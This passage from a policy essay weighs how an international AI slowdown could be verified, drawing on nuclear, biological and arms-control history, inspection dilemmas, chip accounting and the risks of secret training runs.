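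| Secret research on AI algorithms | Almost none | Ordinary software research | Perhaps a few dozen | Months to years | Untested |

A hidden training run differs from the older cases mostly in how quickly it could succeed. The seven undeclared nuclear and biological programmes in Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria stayed secret for eight years on average. If monitors found hidden AI projects at the same pace, they would have about a 1% chance each month of finding a given project, and only a 10% chance of finding a ten-month training run before it ended. But the cheater would first have to collect the chips and build the site, and if that took two years, the chance of discovery before the run ended would rise to about 30%. These figures overstate the monitors' chances, because the average leaves out any programme that nobody has found.

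### Insiders when AI does the research

The record only partly supports the common claim that insiders are the best protection against secret projects. An aircraft maker's leak exposed the German bases in Russia, colleagues' gossip exposed Martin Cline, and a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological programme. An engineer who fled explained what Iraq's enrichment plants were for. But purchase records exposed Iraq's biological weapons, chemical samples exposed North Korea's false declaration, and an intercepted ship exposed Libya's centrifuges.

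AI may weaken this protection by letting fewer people do the work. In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the typical respondent thought the company's newest model had made them about four times as productive. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat smaller. If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, cutting the project's staff from 200 to 50 lowers the chance of a report that year from 87% to about 40%.

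An experiment in April suggests that the number of people needed could fall much further. The company gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent a week on it and achieved 23% of the possible improvement. The agents achieved 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The main thing the agents could not do themselves was choose what to work on, and a few people could do that for a secret project.

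Everyone in a team of 50 would probably know what the work was for, unlike most of the staff in the Soviet biological programme, so each member would be more likely to expose the project. But a government choosing only 50 people could pick the most loyal, and people who know may still stay silent. None of the researchers who knew about He Jiankui's edited embryos went public.

### Chips and uranium, algorithms and biology

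Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium because few factories can make them and a large project needs a lot of them. Governments can therefore try to account for chips as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. The comparison is limited because chips have millions of innocent uses, while highly enriched uranium has few.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes slowly, while the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, the 25 kilograms of uranium needed for a first bomb would shrink to less than one kilogram in three years. A limit on chips or computing that was strict when governments signed it would soon be loose unless they kept lowering it.

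Research on algorithms is closer to biology. It needs little equipment, it looks like permitted work, and a ban on it would depend on what the researcher intends. The gene-splicing pause of 1974–75 seems to have held under similar conditions, but it was short and narrow, and a cheater would have had to publish to get credit. An AI company would gain more from a better algorithm by keeping it secret from rivals. In this respect, secret AI research would be more like the Soviet biological programme.

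Governments also could not enforce a ban by threatening to withdraw grants, as they could with the gene-splicing rules, because the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Governments would need a law, and American companies would want proof that China was enforcing a similar one.

### A legal head start

The Soviet Union prepared for months to resume nuclear testing in 1961 and broke no promise until the first explosion. An AI pause could leave even more room for preparation. Unless the agreement banned these steps, a company could buy chips, build data centres, collect data, improve its algorithms in small experiments and write the code for its next model. It could then start training on the day the pause ended or the day it withdrew from the agreement.

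A party with enough legal chips would have little need to cheat. One million registered chips could openly serve customers during the pause and, once it ended, finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 29 days. The same run would take 100,000 secret chips about ten months. If a two-year pause allowed the world's AI chip capacity to keep doubling every nine months, capacity would be more than six times as large at the end as at the start.

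The remedies that would have helped in 1961 would also help in an AI slowdown. An agreement could require six months' notice before a restart and limit the computing power any party may gather in one place. Notice helps a rival only if it is also ready to restart, and by 1961 the United States had let its test organisation fall apart. AI companies would probably lose fewer skills in a pause, because their staff would keep running and studying existing models.

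Open preparation is still less dangerous than a secret project of the same size, because rivals can see it and match it. Open preparation matters most when one side has far more chips than the other, as the United States does now, so Chinese negotiators might worry more about an American restart than about American cheating.

### Models that stay inside the company

Many rules and monitoring schemes start when a company releases a model. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to build on existing work to monitor releases, and Anthropic has long supported required risk assessments for models that companies sell. But a company can keep a new model for its own staff. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output shows that staff had access to its Mythos Preview model before the release.

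Outsiders who wait for a release could therefore miss the stage that matters most to a slowdown, when a company uses its best model to build the next one. The company would not be breaking any promise to disclose that work. The Los Alamos experiments of 1960–61 were similar in this respect.

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, and would report incidents. So far they depend on each company's consent, and a company with something to hide could decline. Chinese officials would also have little reason to trust American evaluators invited in by an American company.

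### What inspectors learn by accident

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why rivals often refuse the access that would prove they are complying. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. An agreement must therefore let each side see enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

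Their model makes the first requirement exact. Suppose that in any month a secret project has a chance λ of succeeding and monitors have a chance τ of catching it. S is what the cheater loses if the deal collapses, G is the gain from success compared with being caught, and k is the monthly cost of cheating. If a small discount for the future is left out, cheating does not pay when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

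The left side is the chance that the secret comes out, whether the cheater succeeds or is caught, multiplied by the resulting loss. Take S as 10, G as 100 and k as 0.5. If λ is 2%, monitors need at least a 13% chance of catching the cheater each month. If better tools double λ to 4%, the required chance rises to 32%. If the prize G also doubles, because both sides think a lead in AI would be decisive, it rises to 74%.

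The second requirement limits openness. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the inspected side can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

Iraq is their clearest example. The same security office hid Iraq's weapons and guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who investigated the hiding of weapons would also learn how he was protected. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected to his security. American officials wrongly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

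Between the world wars the great powers limited their battleships, which spies could easily count, but not their armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown France how weak British forces were. The inspectors in Germany under the Treaty of Versailles missed much of what Germany was hiding, though British and French officials thought the inspections had worked. Coe and Vaynman cite that belief as evidence that intrusive inspection was technically possible, which gives the inspectors too much credit.

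The INF Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can escape the dilemma. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides settled on much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

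Verifying an AI slowdown would require something like that sensor, and nobody has yet built one that both governments trust. The United States may also have become the side with more to hide. The closed Soviet Union usually resisted inspectors, but American companies now own the most advanced models and would have the most to lose from Chinese inspections.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate, better remote monitoring and more open societies would all ease the problem. A neutral inspectorate helps only if both sides trust it, and Iraq had good reason to distrust its inspectors.

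### Better monitoring can make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies this reasoning to AI. He imagines a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Neither would have to stop training, but each would get warning of what the other was doing. This warning is useful only if neither country expects a small lead to become permanent, because a country that thought its lead decisive would gain nothing by giving warning.

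Even under this agreement, records of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is, and how quickly it could put its chips to military use. A rival could combine these records with satellite images and hiring data, and keep them until better AI could extract more. A government that feared this would share less information. The other side would be less certain of compliance and ask for more access, and opponents at home would use the uncertainty to demand stricter proof. Daley concludes that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

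History supports only parts of this loop. Better seismology led the United States to ask for fewer inspections in the Soviet Union. But the two governments still failed to agree, and opponents of a test ban used the possibility of muffled explosions the way Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to use hypothetical cheating.

Daley offers two ways to slow the loop. The first is to build monitors that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the inspected side audit what they collect. He admits that nobody has shown this to be possible against a hostile state. The second is to have teams that both sides trust test ways of cheating in advance and publish how likely monitors are to catch each one, so that opponents cannot invent a new objection whenever agreement is near.

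He also insists on timely detection, since discovering a forbidden run after the cheater has trained and copied the model is too late. An agreement would need evidence while training is under way, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. These arrangements would take time to develop. An international group of seismologists spent two decades testing ideas later used in the test-ban network, and AI governance probably has to be developed faster than that.

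### Checks within a country and between rivals

Some of the confusion over AI monitoring comes from treating two kinds of nuclear inspection as one. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates them. IAEA inspectors check that a state's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms-control verification checks whether states, usually rivals, are keeping to limits they negotiated with each other. It may involve very intrusive visits, as under the INF Treaty, or only distant instruments, as with the test-ban network.

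AI proposals often combine the IAEA and INF Treaty models. MIRI's draft treaty includes a register of chips, an idea borrowed from the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material. But the IAEA mainly checks countries that have given up nuclear weapons, under a treaty that lets five powers keep theirs. The United States and China would be the most important countries to inspect under an AI agreement, and neither has given up anything. Their relations are closer to those between the United States and the Soviet Union when they agreed the INF Treaty, and they would have to negotiate each right of entry.

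Embedded evaluators check a company's promises to the public and to its own government, so they fit neither model well. They could still help a later agreement with China, because companies would get used to keeping records and having outsiders on site.

Panda and McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear policy, think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology. They want technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. Vaynman's later research suggests why a chance for an agreement might come suddenly. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a new leader or domestic unrest can make rivals more willing to limit their arms.

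### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

Several specialists think AI policy relies too heavily on comparisons with nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that these comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach about AI. They conclude that governing both technologies at home is more urgent and should come before seeking international agreements. Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count, because AI is a general-purpose technology.

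The most systematic version of this criticism, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), predates the 2026 debate. It compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but they are isolated from the rest of the military and the economy. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear know-how but raised no concern about the rest of their defences. They could accept intrusive visits because inspectors would learn little else.

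Vaynman and Volpe describe a "dead zone" of technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Governments have almost never reached agreement on these technologies. Vaynman and Volpe put cyber weapons and drones in this zone and expected AI to join them. They suggested that governments agree on how they may use AI instead of on what they may build, though other governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

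Their conclusion is about controls on military AI, which require inspectors to work out what a system is for. A general limit on training would cover civilian and military models alike, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1920s, when governments could have made tanks easier to control by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have lost the civilian ones. A general limit on AI would likewise delay useful models, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. The dead zone may therefore have more to do with what governments would give up than with whether monitoring can work.

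Even with the limit, inspectors at a data centre might see commercial and military secrets unrelated to the training run.

Another difference is harder to overcome. The nuclear powers limited their missiles partly because each could destroy the other whatever the other did, so a small advantage was worth little. Daley points out that a race for AI may offer no such balance if the winner expects to stay ahead for good. He uses the nuclear record only for its methods, such as how to judge ambiguous evidence and protect secrets. This limit is sensible because those problems arise whenever a suspicious government inspects another. For algorithms, which need no scarce material, the biological record is at least as useful as the nuclear one.

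### Leaders who fear extinction

Researchers at MIRI expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction. They respond to most of these objections by arguing that if national leaders came to share that belief, they would accept intrusive inspections and enforce an agreement because their own survival depended on it.

Under Coe and Vaynman's formula, such a belief could greatly reduce the chance of detection that a deal needs. In the last example, monitors needed a 74% chance of catching the cheater each month. If fear of the alternative made the deal ten times as valuable (S = 100), they would need less than 4%. A leader who thought that success meant extinction would also see nothing to gain by cheating.

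MIRI's argument also explains some past failures to respond. North Korea's nuclear breaches did not threaten most governments, and Western leaders cared more about other aims than about stopping Pakistan's bomb or the Soviet biological programme. A project that might kill everyone would give every government a reason to act, and few would put another aim first.

But the people most likely to cheat would have to share the belief. A leader who thought the danger exaggerated, or trusted his own scientists to control the system, would still see a large prize, and a larger one if he expected everyone else to keep the agreement. Fear can also increase the temptation. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building superintelligence might decide that the safest course was to build it first. Dodge and Hochberg recommend this course when they write that the best counter to a sophisticated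 AI is a better one.

The test-ban talks are a discouraging precedent. Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and both understood what such a war would mean. Yet early the next year they still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, with proposals ranging from three to seven. They did agree to ban tests in the air, which did not require either side to admit the other's inspectors.

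Frightened leaders might also punish the wrong country. In 2003 the American and British governments were sure enough of the danger from Iraq to disregard inspectors who had found no weapons of mass destruction. If the feared weapon could end humanity, a government might attack on weaker evidence than they had against Iraq.

For now, the belief is not widespread among the people who would have to act on it. In November Amodei wrote that building AI safely is possible, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever thought otherwise.
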